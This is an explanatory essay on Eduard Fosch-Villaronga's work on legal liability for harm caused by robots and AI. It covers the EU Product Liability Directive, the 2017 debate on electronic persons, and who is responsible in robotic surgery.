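# Eduard Fosch-Villaronga on liability for harm caused by robots and AI

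## Fosch-Villaronga's work and the law it addresses

Eduard Fosch-Villaronga is a legal scholar who works on the regulation of robots and AI, especially machines that help care for people. He is a qualified lawyer in Spain and received his doctorate in 2017 from a joint European programme coordinated by the University of Bologna. His thesis, *Towards a Legal end Ethical Framework for Personal Care Robots* (2017), covers robots that carry a person, robots that physically assist a person, and mobile servant robots in the home. In 2018, at Queen Mary University of London, he began working on "cloud robotics", in which a robot relies on remote servers for part of its computing. In *Cloud Robotics Law and Regulation*, Fosch-Villaronga and Millard pointed out that writers on robot law focused on the robot and largely ignored the remote processing, while writers on cloud computing rarely dealt with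 machines that interact with people.

Fosch-Villaronga has worked at Leiden University in the Netherlands since January 2019. Leiden University's *Eduard Fosch Villaronga* lists him as Associate Professor and Director of Research at eLaw, the university's Center for Law and Digital Technologies. His book *Robots, Healthcare, and the Law* (2019), which grew out of his early work, has a chapter on responsibility, liability and accountability. The book concludes that broad legal principles are too abstract to guide the makers of care robots, who would be better served by impact assessments of particular machines. Since 2023 he has led SAFE and SOUND, a five-year project with 1.5 million euros from the European Research Council, which uses data from robot testing zones to inform policy. In Leiden University's *Eduard Fosch-Villaronga awarded ERC Starting Grant*, he complained that policies for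 healthcare robots are scattered and uneven, so that developers miss legal requirements and patients may come to harm. Much of his writing is about safety standards, privacy and bias, but he has returned for years to the question of who is responsible when an autonomous machine harms someone. His answers respond to existing law and are hard to understand without it.

### Who has to pay, and who can

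The general route to compensation is fault-based liability, under which the person who caused the harm must compensate the victim only if they acted carelessly or wrongfully. Someone hurt by a robot who takes this route has to identify a specific instance of carelessness, such as an engineer skipping a test or an owner ignoring a warning light. Under strict liability, the duty to compensate does not depend on carelessness, so a manufacturer may have to pay even if it took all the care a careful manufacturer would.

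Both routes depend on there being a person who can owe money. In law, a person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties, own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Humans are "natural persons", while a company or a foundation is a "legal person" with rights and duties separate from those of the people who run it. The victim of a faulty car can therefore sue the carmaker and collect from its bank account without first finding an engineer who was at fault.

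The law treats a robot as a thing that cannot own property or be sued, so any claim over its behaviour must be made against a human or an organisation. Legislators could in principle change this, just as they gave companies legal personality. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots.

### What the 1985 directive asks of a victim

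The EU chose strict liability for defective products. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), usually called the 1985 Product Liability Directive, makes a producer liable for damage that a defect in the product causes. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018), strict liability was chosen because any other sort would have left victims with almost insurmountable difficulties of proof, and because a producer can build the cost of compensation into the price. The European Parliament (2024) has since backed a successor that repeals the 1985 directive, but the older text is the background to most of Fosch-Villaronga's writing on responsibility.

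Even under strict liability, Article 4 requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them.

Damage means death, personal injury, or harm above a threshold of 500 euros to property for private use. It does not include harm to the defective product itself or to business property, such as a company car.

A product is defective when it lacks "the safety which a person is entitled to expect". A court considers how the producer presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and when the producer put it into circulation (roughly, released it onto the market). How well a product works is a matter for sales law, so a vacuum cleaner that gives electric shocks is defective in this sense, but one that only leaves dust behind is not.

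Courts have some room in deciding causation. The European Commission notes that in a 2017 case against the drug company Sanofi Pasteur, the EU's Court of Justice let national courts rely on serious, specific and consistent evidence even without conclusive scientific evidence.

The Council of the European Communities also made it easy to find a defendant. "Producer" covers the manufacturer of the finished product, the maker of a component, a firm that puts its own brand on the product, and the importer. If nobody can identify the producer, the shop or other supplier is liable instead. If several of these are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of them, and they can then divide the cost among themselves. No contract term can remove this right. The victim must sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity, and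 within ten years of the date the producer put that particular item into circulation.

Once the victim has proved the three elements, the producer can still escape by proving a defence. Some defences rarely matter for a robot on general sale, such as never having put the product into circulation, or having made it outside any business. A component maker can also blame the design of the product into which another firm fitted the component. Two others matter a great deal for robots:

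- **The later defect.** The producer is not liable if it is probable that the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation, or came into being afterwards. "Probable" is a fairly low bar.
- **The development risk.** The producer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test concerns the state of knowledge, so a producer who simply failed to read the literature gets no help from it.

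The development-risk defence brings an element of fault into strict liability, since it excuses a producer who could not have known about the defect. The directive therefore lets member states refuse it. By the European Commission's count, five have done so, but only Finland and Luxembourg refuse it for all products. Hungary refuses it for medicines, Spain for medicines and food, and France for products that come from the human body. A robot maker can therefore use the defence nearly everywhere in the EU.

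The Commission's contractor found 798 product liability claims in national courts between 2000 and 2016, of which about 60% succeeded. National databases are patchy, so the true number of claims is probably higher. Hardly any of the claims concerned new digital products. The contractor found one Bulgarian case about lost data, in which the owner of a failed external hard disk sought around 800 euros and lost because they could not prove that the information was on the disk before it broke. Consumer organisations had already told the Commission that the burden of proof was unfair for technical products because victims could not get the essential information. Producers and insurers answered that any relaxation of the burden would bring a rush of minor claims.

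### Safety law comes first, liability law afterwards

Liability law determines who pays after an accident, whereas product safety law is meant to prevent accidents by setting rules that a product must meet before and while it is sold. The EU has product safety rules for machinery, toys, radio equipment and medical devices, among others. Fosch-Villaronga has been more directly involved in product safety law. He advised the Commission on revising the General Product Safety Directive and sits on an international committee that writes safety requirements for service robots.

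A maker can obey the safety rules and still lose a liability case. Compliance is a defence only where the defect is due to a mandatory regulation, meaning that the authorities in effect required the dangerous feature. Following a voluntary industry standard is no defence, as the European Commission points out, and much of the detailed guidance for robots takes the form of such standards. Good safety rules do reduce the number of victims who need to sue, but Fosch-Villaronga doubts that the existing ones are good enough for robots. In a 2019 position paper he observed that legislators had mostly designed safety requirements for "things working in isolation", and mainly for industrial settings. A robot used in someone's home and connected to other firms' servers does not match those conditions.

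### The vacuum cleaner, as sold and as modified

*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) contrasts surgical robots with a simpler case, a household robot, taken from the American legal scholar Ryan Calo. If a Roomba, iRobot's robotic vacuum cleaner, hurts someone while vacuuming, iRobot will probably be liable, because it built the hardware and wrote the software. If someone has modified the Roomba or used it for another purpose, iRobot might try to avoid liability. Calo was writing about US law in *The Need to Be Open* (2014), and he had real cases of unusual use in mind. Somebody had hacked a Roomba to re-enact the video game Frogger on the streets of Austin, Texas, and other owners had used theirs for a "baby rodeo".

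European law reaches much the same result. Suppose the machine's drop sensor misses the top stair, and the machine falls and breaks a visitor's foot.

If the robot is still as it was sold, the visitor has a poor fault-based case against the owner, who only switched on a vacuum cleaner. To succeed against iRobot on the same basis, the visitor would have to find a careless decision somewhere inside the company. Under the 1985 directive, the visitor needs to prove only damage, a defect and a causal link between them. The broken foot is the damage. The robot is defective because people are entitled to expect that one sold for use in homes will not fall down the stairs, and the link between the fall and the injury is plain. It makes no difference that the visitor never bought anything from iRobot. The company could try to show that the sensor probably broke later, perhaps because the owner dropped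 the machine. The development-risk defence would fail, since the risk of falling down stairs was already known when the robot was sold.

If the owner has installed home-made software that makes the robot faster and ignores the sensor, iRobot can argue that the defect arose after the robot left the factory, since it stopped at stairs then. The visitor can still claim against the owner for the broken foot under national rules on fault, which the directive leaves unchanged, and this time the owner's carelessness is easy to show. However, the owner may not be able to pay.

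If a faulty factory sensor and the owner's software both contributed to the harm, iRobot owes the visitor full compensation, because under Article 8 a third party's contribution does not reduce the producer's liability. If the owner had been injured instead, a court could have reduced or refused compensation.

A maker cannot always easily defeat a claim over a modified robot, because defectiveness depends partly on the use one could reasonably expect. Calo (2011), in an article on "open robotics", reports that so many owners were hacking their Roombas that iRobot published an official interface specification and released a stripped-down model for experiments. A company that supplies tools for modifying its robots will have trouble arguing that it did not expect owners to modify them.

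Calo worried more about robots that are open by design, with no set function, modular hardware, and software that anyone can write. The hardware, operating system and application may each come from a different party, and the victim will sue whichever has the most money. Calo wanted Congress to give makers of open platforms a narrow immunity for what users do with them, because he feared that firms would otherwise build only closed robots. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues use Calo's vacuum cleaner example but do not take up his proposal for immunity. They want to work out which of the parties is responsible.

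### A robot that learns, with several firms behind it

After a few more years of development, the vacuum cleaner could learn its household's habits. One firm might build it, another might process its maps on remote servers, and a third might supply the voice control, with new software arriving every month. After half a year, it could learn that the hallway is empty at night and start cleaning there in the dark. The owner's mother could then trip over it and break a hip.

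Her hip injury is still easy to prove. If she had lost data instead, she might have fared no better than the Bulgarian with the hard disk.

The defect is harder to prove. Two identical robots from the same production line may behave differently after six months in different homes, so she cannot simply compare hers with one that works properly. The manufacturer will add that the robot had no such habit when it went into circulation, which is the later-defect defence again. Her best reply is that the defect was there from the first day, because nothing in the learning system stopped it from picking up a dangerous habit. That seems right, but the manufacturer can then turn to the development-risk defence and argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of learning going wrong. That argument gets weaker with every published failure of a learning system. The 1985 text has no rule on learning,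 so a court would have to decide how much of the robot's later behaviour was already present in the product the manufacturer sold.

Causation may be the hardest problem for claimants. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues describe chains of providers and sub-providers that are often opaque "even to the parties involved" and very often end with each party blaming another. They write that to establish causation, a claimant may need information about the specific incident and probably also about how the whole robotic system works. The woman with the broken hip does not have this information, which is held by the companies. Drawing on the earlier research with Millard, they add that some risks arise from how components controlled by different firms interact, even when no single firm has acted incompetently.

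Under the directive, she can sue the manufacturer of the finished robot for the whole sum without working out each firm's share. But she must still show that a product was defective, and the company that processes the maps may be selling a service. The Court of Justice has held that the directive does not cover the liability of service providers, so her claim against that company would depend on national law, and quite possibly on proof of fault.

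A victim suing a manufacturer in the EU does not have to prove carelessness. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues make the victim's position sound worse than this. They write that litigation over device malfunctions and medical malpractice relies mainly on fault, and they describe a claim against a robot provider as one for failing to take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks. That description may fit a claim against a surgeon or a hospital. Their point about access to information holds whether or not liability depends on fault.

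Difficulty getting evidence does not show that no one is responsible. The woman in the hallway may lose her case because she cannot get the records, even if one of the firms is responsible. Some philosophers make the much stronger claim that there is a "responsibility gap", meaning that no human can fairly bear responsibility for what a machine does after it learns to change its own rules of action.

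## The 2017 debate on electronic persons

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in a 2004 article on learning machines. Matthias argued that manufacturers and operators are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine changes its own rules as it works, they lose that control, and it becomes unfair to hold them responsible for the result. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament used similar reasoning to call for new laws.

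### What the Parliament asked for

In its resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool of its maker, owner or user. It said that once robots can make autonomous decisions, the traditional rules no longer identify who should pay. It also considered the 1985 Product Liability Directive too narrow, which it said covers only a robot's "manufacturing defects". The directive is broader than that, since a dangerous design can also make a product defective.

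A resolution of this kind does not create law. The Parliament can ask the European Commission to propose legislation, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons, according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017).

The European Parliament's press release from that afternoon records the vote as 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, but the Parliament's online summary of the procedure gives 451, 138 and 20. The first count is better supported, since Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) also reported it the next day. The majority was large on either count, and the passage on electronic persons stayed in the text. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who had steered the text through the Parliament, was still disappointed because right-wing parties had refused to consider how robots might affect jobs.

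The last of six options that the Parliament wanted the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" was to give robots a legal status of their own at some later date. Under this option, "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" might count as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties, for example by concluding contracts. The Parliament did not define "most sophisticated". Elsewhere in the resolution, members wrote that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". Many participants in the later debate overlooked that the members had asked only for a study of a distant possibility.

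The other five options are about money. Producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to buy insurance, as car owners do. Car insurance covers human mistakes, but the Parliament wanted robot insurance to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. A compensation fund would pay where there was no insurance, though members wanted it to do more. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund or jointly took out insurance could receive limited liability in return.

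The Parliament did not decide whether there should be one fund for all smart autonomous robots or one for each category, or whether contributors should pay once or regularly. Each robot would have a number in a public register, where anyone dealing with it could look up who had contributed to its fund and the limits of its liability for property damage. For other harm, such as a broken hip, members insisted that no future law should reduce compensation merely because a machine had caused it.

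The Parliament also left open what a victim would have to prove, and asked the Commission to evaluate two approaches. Under strict liability as the Parliament described it, the victim would need to show only the damage and its link to the robot's harmful functioning. That would improve on the 1985 directive, which also requires proof of a defect. A "risk management" approach would instead place liability on whoever was in a position to reduce the risk and deal with its effects.

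### A gap that people choose

Fosch-Villaronga was finishing his doctoral thesis while the Parliament went from a draft report in May 2016 to the vote, and he commented on both texts. He read the Parliament as believing in the responsibility gap. In his thesis, he summarized Matthias's theory of the gap as implying that robots should bear responsibility for their own autonomous decisions. Matthias concluded only that humans could not fairly bear that responsibility, and a separate argument is needed to show that robots should.

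Fosch-Villaronga used the work of Deborah Johnson, an American scholar of computer ethics, to challenge the idea of a responsibility gap. Johnson pointed out that for nobody to answer for a machine, somebody has to decide to build one that people cannot control, and everybody else, especially consumers, has to accept that no human is responsible for it. The gap therefore depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. Future generations could accept such machines or hold each contributor to a robot accountable.

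Fosch-Villaronga doubted that people would accept electronic persons. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, and when YouTube's app for children turned out to contain unsuitable videos, people immediately asked who was to blame and expected somebody to make sure it did not happen again.

Johnson's reply is stronger as a point about law than about morality. A legislature can make manufacturers pay for whatever their learning robots do, and strict liability already does much of this. But a law cannot make it fair to blame an engineer for what the engineer could not have foreseen, so Matthias may well be right about blame. The victim mostly needs compensation, though, and strict liability can provide it even when no one deserves blame.

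Fosch-Villaronga clarified the debate by separating three words that people often use as synonyms. Responsibility is the duty to answer for an act and repair the harm. Liability is responsibility that the law imposes, and accountability is the duty to explain and justify what one did. He noted that most Romance languages use a single word for all three. In his reading of Johnson, learning robots leave responsibility and liability intact and mainly threaten accountability, because it becomes hard to say who should explain the machine's behaviour.

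As for the robot itself, he wrote that robots are not legal entities and so cannot be held responsible. That was a statement about the law of 2017, and he did not insist that it should stay that way. He looked at several existing models for a new status:

- Companies are legal persons although they have no mind or body.
- Animals enjoy some legal protection because they can suffer.
- A 1999 American model law lets "electronic agents" form contracts on behalf of people.
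- In ancient Rome a master could set aside a sum of money, the *peculium*, with which a slave could trade.

Writers who wanted to extend legal rights to robots, such as Migle Laukyte and Kate Darling, mostly wanted to protect the machines from abuse, as the law protects animals. Such protection would not help people harmed by robots. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner had argued that society instead needs protection from electronic agents.

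Fosch-Villaronga suggested that lawmakers might instead create "robothood", a new kind of status not modelled on that of companies or animals, since robots are neither. He barely developed the idea, and did not say what duties robothood would bring, where a robot's money would come from or which robots would qualify. He recommended only that policymakers clarify whether robots deserve a place in the legal system, and on what terms.

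### When the teacher is another robot

He was more definite about the Parliament's plan for dividing liability. Under the adopted text, each responsible party's share should depend on "the actual level of instructions given to the robot" and on the robot's autonomy. The greater the robot's ability to learn or act alone, and the longer its training, "the greater the responsibility of its trainer should be".

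The thesis quotes an earlier version that referred to a "teacher" instead of the trainer and provided that a robot's greater autonomy should lower the responsibility of the other parties. Removing that provision was sensible, because a manufacturer could have reduced its own liability by giving its robots more autonomy.

The adopted rule is still hard to apply. Members warned against confusing skills that a robot gets from training with skills that it learns by itself. Yet under their formula, the trainer's responsibility grows with the robot's ability to learn, even though the trainer contributes less to the skills of a robot that learns more by itself. The vacuum cleaner that learned to clean a dark hallway may have had no trainer, since its owners simply lived in the house.

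Fosch-Villaronga's objection starts with robots that share what they learn through remote servers. In one of his invented cases, an elderly man lives with a servant robot that does his shopping. He cannot sleep and is wary of pharmaceutical drugs, so he asks the robot for help. The robot consults other robots and the internet, and the next day a box of marijuana arrives. Fosch-Villaronga based the story partly on the Random Darknet Shopper, a 2014 art project in which a program bought random goods online, some of them illegal.

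Fosch-Villaronga asked whether the teacher of a robot in Singapore should be responsible for what another robot did with the lesson in Australia. It may be extremely difficult to find out who taught what to whom, for example if a robot in the Netherlands uploaded the lesson. If the teacher is itself a robot, the rule that makes teachers responsible assigns responsibility to something that nobody can sue.

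He was also sceptical of "reversibility", the Parliament's idea that users should be able to undo a robot's actions and so perhaps avoid liability for them. This works for a deleted file but not for physical harm, such as when a robot runs over a child.

### Anna, the nursing home and the manufacturer

Another of his cases involves such an accident. Anna lives in a nursing home that lends its residents autonomous "person carriers", which are like self-driving wheelchairs. On the way to the garden, hers runs over a child visiting a grandmother. The child's mother sues Anna, who says that the nursing home is responsible. The home blames the carrier, because it was working autonomously. The manufacturer says that its responsibility ended with the warranty.

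The last two answers are bad. The carrier cannot be a defendant, and the end of a warranty does not end the child's rights under the 1985 directive.

Fosch-Villaronga thought the right approach to liability for person carriers depended on the carrier and its surroundings. Driverless carriers in Masdar City, Abu Dhabi, run on a closed circuit away from other people, and he saw no need for new liability rules there. A carrier in an old building full of residents, or in the street, is closer to a self-driving car. He noted that two American scholars, Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor, had proposed in 2012 that the makers of such cars should assume responsibility, and that Mercedes, Google and Volvo had said in 2015 that they would accept liability. He wrote that the makers of person carriers should perhaps do the same.

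Fosch-Villaronga thought the European Parliament's preference for strict liability ignored too many differences between robots. His main example was shared control, in which the user steers and the machine corrects. In such cases, the manufacturer might be responsible in the broad sense without being liable for every accident.

The thesis is weaker on the existing directive. Fosch-Villaronga treats the development-risk defence, which is only an exception, as the general framework, though he applies it sensibly. Developers of self-driving cars already had very detailed maps that included the exact position of kerbs. A company that sent carriers onto the street without comparable technology would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the danger.

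Most of his practical measures would provide evidence. A "black box" would record what Anna's carrier did, and courts should accept the recording as proof. Since it would also record where Anna goes, he wanted encryption or restricted access. A record of movements may not show why a learning machine made them, and he wrote that even engineers sometimes cannot tell. He therefore wanted robots to have self-explaining systems that help users and judges find the error. Shared autonomy could also help if it were clear which movements came from the user and which from the machine.

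Insurance would pay for harm that these measures failed to prevent, but he thought the cover should vary with the type of robot. The Parliament had referred to "autonomous robots" without making clear whether a driverless underground vehicle would need the same policy as an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears. He also recommended test sites where makers could find dangers before sale, and standard terms for dividing responsibility, which he later developed as "Robo-terms". None of these measures would require giving the robot any legal status.

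### One defendant with money

The case for electronic persons is better than its critics often admit. The woman who tripped over the learning vacuum cleaner faces several companies that can blame one another. If the robot were a legal person with an entry in a register and an insurance policy, she could sue the robot and leave the companies to argue among themselves. In the European Parliament's record of the vote, Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian member, argued that the idea would make compensation easier where nobody can attribute full responsibility to a human. A robot's lack of consciousness is not a reason to reject the idea, because people routinely sue companies, which also lack consciousness.

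Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published the best-known academic reply in 2017. They agreed that legislators could make robots legal persons, since the law can grant some of the rights and duties of personhood without the rest. But they worried that a business could assign its riskiest work to a robot with few assets, so that victims with a claim against the robot would recover little or nothing. The usual sanctions would also do little to deter a robot, which does not fear prison or bankruptcy. They concluded that the difficulty of holding electronic persons to account outweighed any interest that the status might protect.

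In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against the proposal. They disputed the claim that liability for damage caused by robots was impossible to prove, and they thought the Parliament had overrated even the most advanced robots, partly under the influence of science fiction. They also rejected three possible models for robots' legal status. If robots were like natural persons, they would acquire human rights such as dignity and citizenship. If they were like companies, they would need humans to represent and direct them. A trust, in which one party manages property for another, would also ultimately need a human trustee.

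The first of these points has little force against the resolution, in which members asked for a status tied to paying for damage and dealing with third parties. The point about companies matters more. The comparison makes electronic persons sound ordinary, but a company acts through people whom a court can question and sometimes punish. If a robot needed such people behind it, making it an electronic person would not close the responsibility gap.

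The Commission's own expert group on liability and new technologies reached a similar view in 2019. Its members wrote that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for purposes of liability. Harm caused by even a fully autonomous machine can generally be traced to risks that existing people or companies created. When it cannot, they preferred new laws addressed to individuals over a new category of person.

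The experts also argued that an electronic person would be worth suing only if it had funds of its own, and that those funds would in effect cap what a victim could recover. Victims would then try to claim against the people behind the robot, as they already do when a company cannot pay. The group took no position on uses of personhood outside liability.

This seems decisive on compensation. The advantages for the victim come from the register, the insurance and the fund, which the Parliament had listed as options separate from personhood. A pedestrian can claim on a car's insurance even though no car is a legal person. If the law can make an owner set money aside in the robot's name, it can also make the owner buy insurance. Personhood mainly adds a limit on what the humans owe, which protects them at the victim's expense.

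### After robothood

Fosch-Villaronga had been interested in more than personhood from the start. He, Christoph Lutz and Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux later published the results of four workshops on social robots held between 2015 and 2017. The experts at these workshops worried about legal uncertainty, robots acting autonomously, privacy, jobs and the loss of human contact. According to his thesis, everyone at one of the 2016 workshops agreed that an international document on such robots was important.

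In a 2022 paper on surgery, Fosch-Villaronga and his co-authors warned against extending responsibility to the surgical robot. This was a clear change from 2017, when he was still prepared to consider a new legal status for robots. The practical change is smaller, because even in his thesis he expected the creators of robots to bear some responsibility in any case.

*Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (Pizzetti, 2025) describes "electronic personality" as an earlier hypothesis of the European Parliament and finds that the EU now treats even the most advanced AI systems as products with different levels of risk. The Revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, likewise holds businesses liable and creates no electronic persons. Scholars still discuss whether much more capable machines might one day need a legal status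 for reasons unrelated to compensation.

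## Who is responsible in robotic surgery

Fosch-Villaronga's later work on responsibility concerns machines that depend on several organisations. In 2019, Fosch Villaronga and Millard concluded from cloud robotics that there may be no single culprit when different firms' parts interact badly. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues applied this lesson to robotic surgery in 2022.

Suppose a hospital's network delivers the camera picture to the surgeon half a second late. The network company promised only to keep the delay under a second, but the robot's software assumes a nearly live picture. Both products work as described, yet the surgeon cuts tissue that has already moved. This risk is general because, according to *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, 2020), all robots that surgeons operate from a console currently need a network connection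 to work properly.

Someone may have to compensate the patient even if no one was at fault. Under strict liability, a court would consider whether the robot was safe enough to run on the networks its manufacturer could expect hospitals to use. If it was not, the manufacturer owes compensation even though its software met the specification. The patient is in a worse position if the hospital assembled the system from parts it bought separately, because no company sold the whole system.

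### Six levels of autonomy

Carmakers have a standard scale for how much of the driving a car does by itself. In 2017 the robotics researcher Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a similar scale for medical robots, which Fosch-Villaronga and his co-authors adapted to surgery. Yang's levels are roughly these:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | Performs every action |
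| 1, assistance | Guides or restrains the surgeon's hand | Keeps continuous control |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a set task, such as a row of stitches | Starts and stops the task |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes strategies and carries out one of them | Chooses or approves the strategy |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions and acts on them | Supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

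A level 1 robot might push back against the surgeon's hand as the blade gets close to fragile tissue. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues group levels 0 and 1 together and include the Yomi dental robot in that group. They place the da Vinci, which a surgeon steers from a console, at level 2, and supervised machines such as ROBODOC at levels 3 and 4.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues seem to put the da Vinci at the wrong level of autonomy. They describe robots of its type as having no autonomous elements, which is level 0 on Yang's scale. A year earlier, in the journal letter *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) had written that most surgical robots were at level 3. The inconsistency matters because they want policymakers to write guidance on responsibility for each level. A manufacturer and a hospital cannot divide responsibility by level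 if they disagree about the level of the world's best-known surgical robot.

### From performance to oversight

Yang's group had written that human oversight decreases as medical robots become more autonomous. In the 2021 letter, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues replied that oversight increases while the surgeon's active performance decreases. The dispute is partly about words, since a surgeon who no longer holds the instruments has less control but more to supervise.

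More importantly, Fosch-Villaronga and his co-authors list in their 2022 paper three tasks that humans still perform even with the most advanced robots then in use. The surgeon chooses among the strategies that the robot proposes. Staff position the patient, which matters a great deal because the robot cannot see the patient or understand the context. The team also configures the robot by entering the patient's details, loading the images and placing the sensors. A mistake in any of these tasks can cause a robot that is working properly to injure someone, so they think talk of a responsibility gap is exaggerated.

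In July 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported in *Science Robotics* that its robot, SRT-H, had completed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on eight organs taken from pigs, succeeding every time without human help. One trained model selected the next step and expressed it as an instruction in ordinary language, and another turned the instruction into movement. The robot also corrected its own mistakes. The choice of what to do next, which Fosch-Villaronga and his co-authors treated as the surgeon's in 2022, can therefore partly pass to the machine. However, people still prepared and positioned the organs, and tissue outside the body does not bleed or move with breathing.

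Ordinary surgery is far less automated. In *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026) put the number of robot-assisted operations at more than six million a year. Every legal case in their table of examples involves a da Vinci, so courts have mostly dealt with robots that are supposed to move only when the surgeon does.

At higher levels of autonomy, supervision can be a poor basis for blame. A surgeon who approves a plan on a screen and then has half a second to notice that the blade is off course has a formal duty to supervise but little power to fulfil it. The 2021 letter warns against placing a "disproportionate burden of responsibility" on one party, but it does not specify how much time or information a supervisor needs before it is fair to hold them responsible.

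### The misplaced patient and the wrong path

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues use two cases that mirror each other to show that whoever makes the harmful movement may not be responsible for it.

In one example, the robot cuts the wrong tissue because the staff positioned the patient incorrectly. The robot followed its plan exactly, but the plan was made for a patient lying two centimetres further to the left. The hospital or its staff are at fault, but the patient may also have a claim against the manufacturer. A manufacturer can expect that hospital staff will sometimes position a patient badly. If a simple check could have detected the error before the first cut, people may be entitled to expect that check, and a robot without it may be defective. The hospital's carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.

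In the other case, the surgeon makes the harmful cut along a path the robot selected. Here the manufacturer looks responsible, because a robot that plans a path through an artery is not safe. The surgeon is also at fault if a careful colleague would have seen the artery and rejected the plan. If nobody could have seen it on the available images, it is hard to call the surgeon careless.

In both cases, the answer depends on where the patient lay, what the robot proposed and what the surgeon could see before approving it. The patient is unlikely to have records of any of this.

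### Malfunction, misuse and bad training

Responsibility is easier to assign in simpler accidents. If a piece of the robot breaks off and falls into the patient, the patient has a product liability claim against the manufacturer. If the surgeon steers a working robot into the bowel, the patient has a malpractice claim against the surgeon or the hospital. A surgeon can also be liable for failing to tell the patient about the robot's risks or about a lack of experience with it.

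Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues write that where nobody reports a breakdown, liability shifts to the surgeon "almost intrinsically". That may describe what tends to happen, but it would be a bad rule, because the surgeon would be liable when software selects a dangerous path without breaking down in any way the people in the room would notice.

Training makes it harder to divide responsibility. Manufacturers and hospitals share the job of teaching surgeons to use a robot, and the training usually covers only that particular machine. A surgeon sued for misuse can therefore answer that the manufacturer's training was inadequate. Without an agreed standard, a court has little to measure the training against. A robot can also stall without hurting anyone, leaving the surgeon to finish by hand. The patient may then be harmed because the changeover took too long or because the surgeon had little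 practice in operating manually.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) describes a chest operation in which an electronic part failed and the robot reported an error from which it could not recover. The team had not properly learned how to handle such errors. The surgeon apparently chose to work the camera by hand instead of switching to conventional surgery, the operation became very long, and the patient was injured. The manufacturer, the trainers and the surgeon each contributed to the injury.

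American cases are just as mixed. Keenan and colleagues list a $700,000 settlement over a liver cut that happened after a robot arm moved spontaneously. The claim alleged both malfunction and improper use. Another settlement, for $950,000, concerned a patient's position during prostate surgery. In a case about a death after a robotic hysterectomy, the verdict assigned 40% of the fault to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital.

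### Where the figures come from

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues report that nearly 62% of injuries in robotic surgery involved device malfunctions, 7.1% were due to operator errors and 6.3% to improper positioning of the patient. They took these figures from Alemzadeh and colleagues, who studied 10,624 reports about surgical robots in a public database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covering 2000 to 2013.

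The 62% figure correctly describes the reports, representing 254 of 410 injury reports from 2000 to 2012, which the researchers read by hand. But it does not show that malfunctions cause 62% of injuries. About 98% of all the reports came from manufacturers and distributors, and Alemzadeh's team warn that events without a device problem are less likely to get into the database. A surgeon's mistake with a working robot may never appear there, so the true share is probably lower. The figure for positioning is also too high, because it combines 17 reports of bad positioning (4.1%) with nine of burns near the incisions.

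Their figure for deaths is out of date. They attribute 33.7% of patient deaths to the inherent risks of the illness and the surgery, the figure in an earlier draft, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. The published study attributes 50% (43 of 86 deaths) to those risks, ten deaths to the patient's history and six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The other 27 reports give no cause.

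The claim that nearly 43% of equipment failures in surgery come from incorrect configuration and settings has a bigger problem. Fosch-Villaronga and his co-authors cite Alemzadeh's study for it, but the only similar number there is the 43.1% of system errors after which the team restarted the robot. The figure seems to come from *Surgical technology and operating-room safety failures* (2013), a review of 28 studies of operating rooms in general. Eight of the studies allowed the reviewers to divide equipment failures into types:

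- configuration and settings, 43.4%
- availability of equipment, 37.3%
- direct malfunction, 33.5%

These figures add up to more than 100%, so they are not separate shares of one total, and they are not about robots in particular. The number was cited to show that humans often cause what looks like a machine's failure. Alemzadeh and colleagues support this point without that number. They found that wrong cable connections, wrong settings for the electrical cutting tools and inadequate checks were among the common practices that contributed to serious accidents, though they do not say how often each occurred.

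Newer figures depend just as much on who collects them. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found hardware failure in 304 of 546 events in the FDA's reports on robot-assisted hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. By contrast, Keenan and colleagues examined 61 American malpractice cases and concluded that most claims relate to human error. Manufacturers report problems with devices, whereas patients mostly sue over what the surgeon did, so we can't use either set of figures to decide how responsibility should be divided.

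### What medical device law requires

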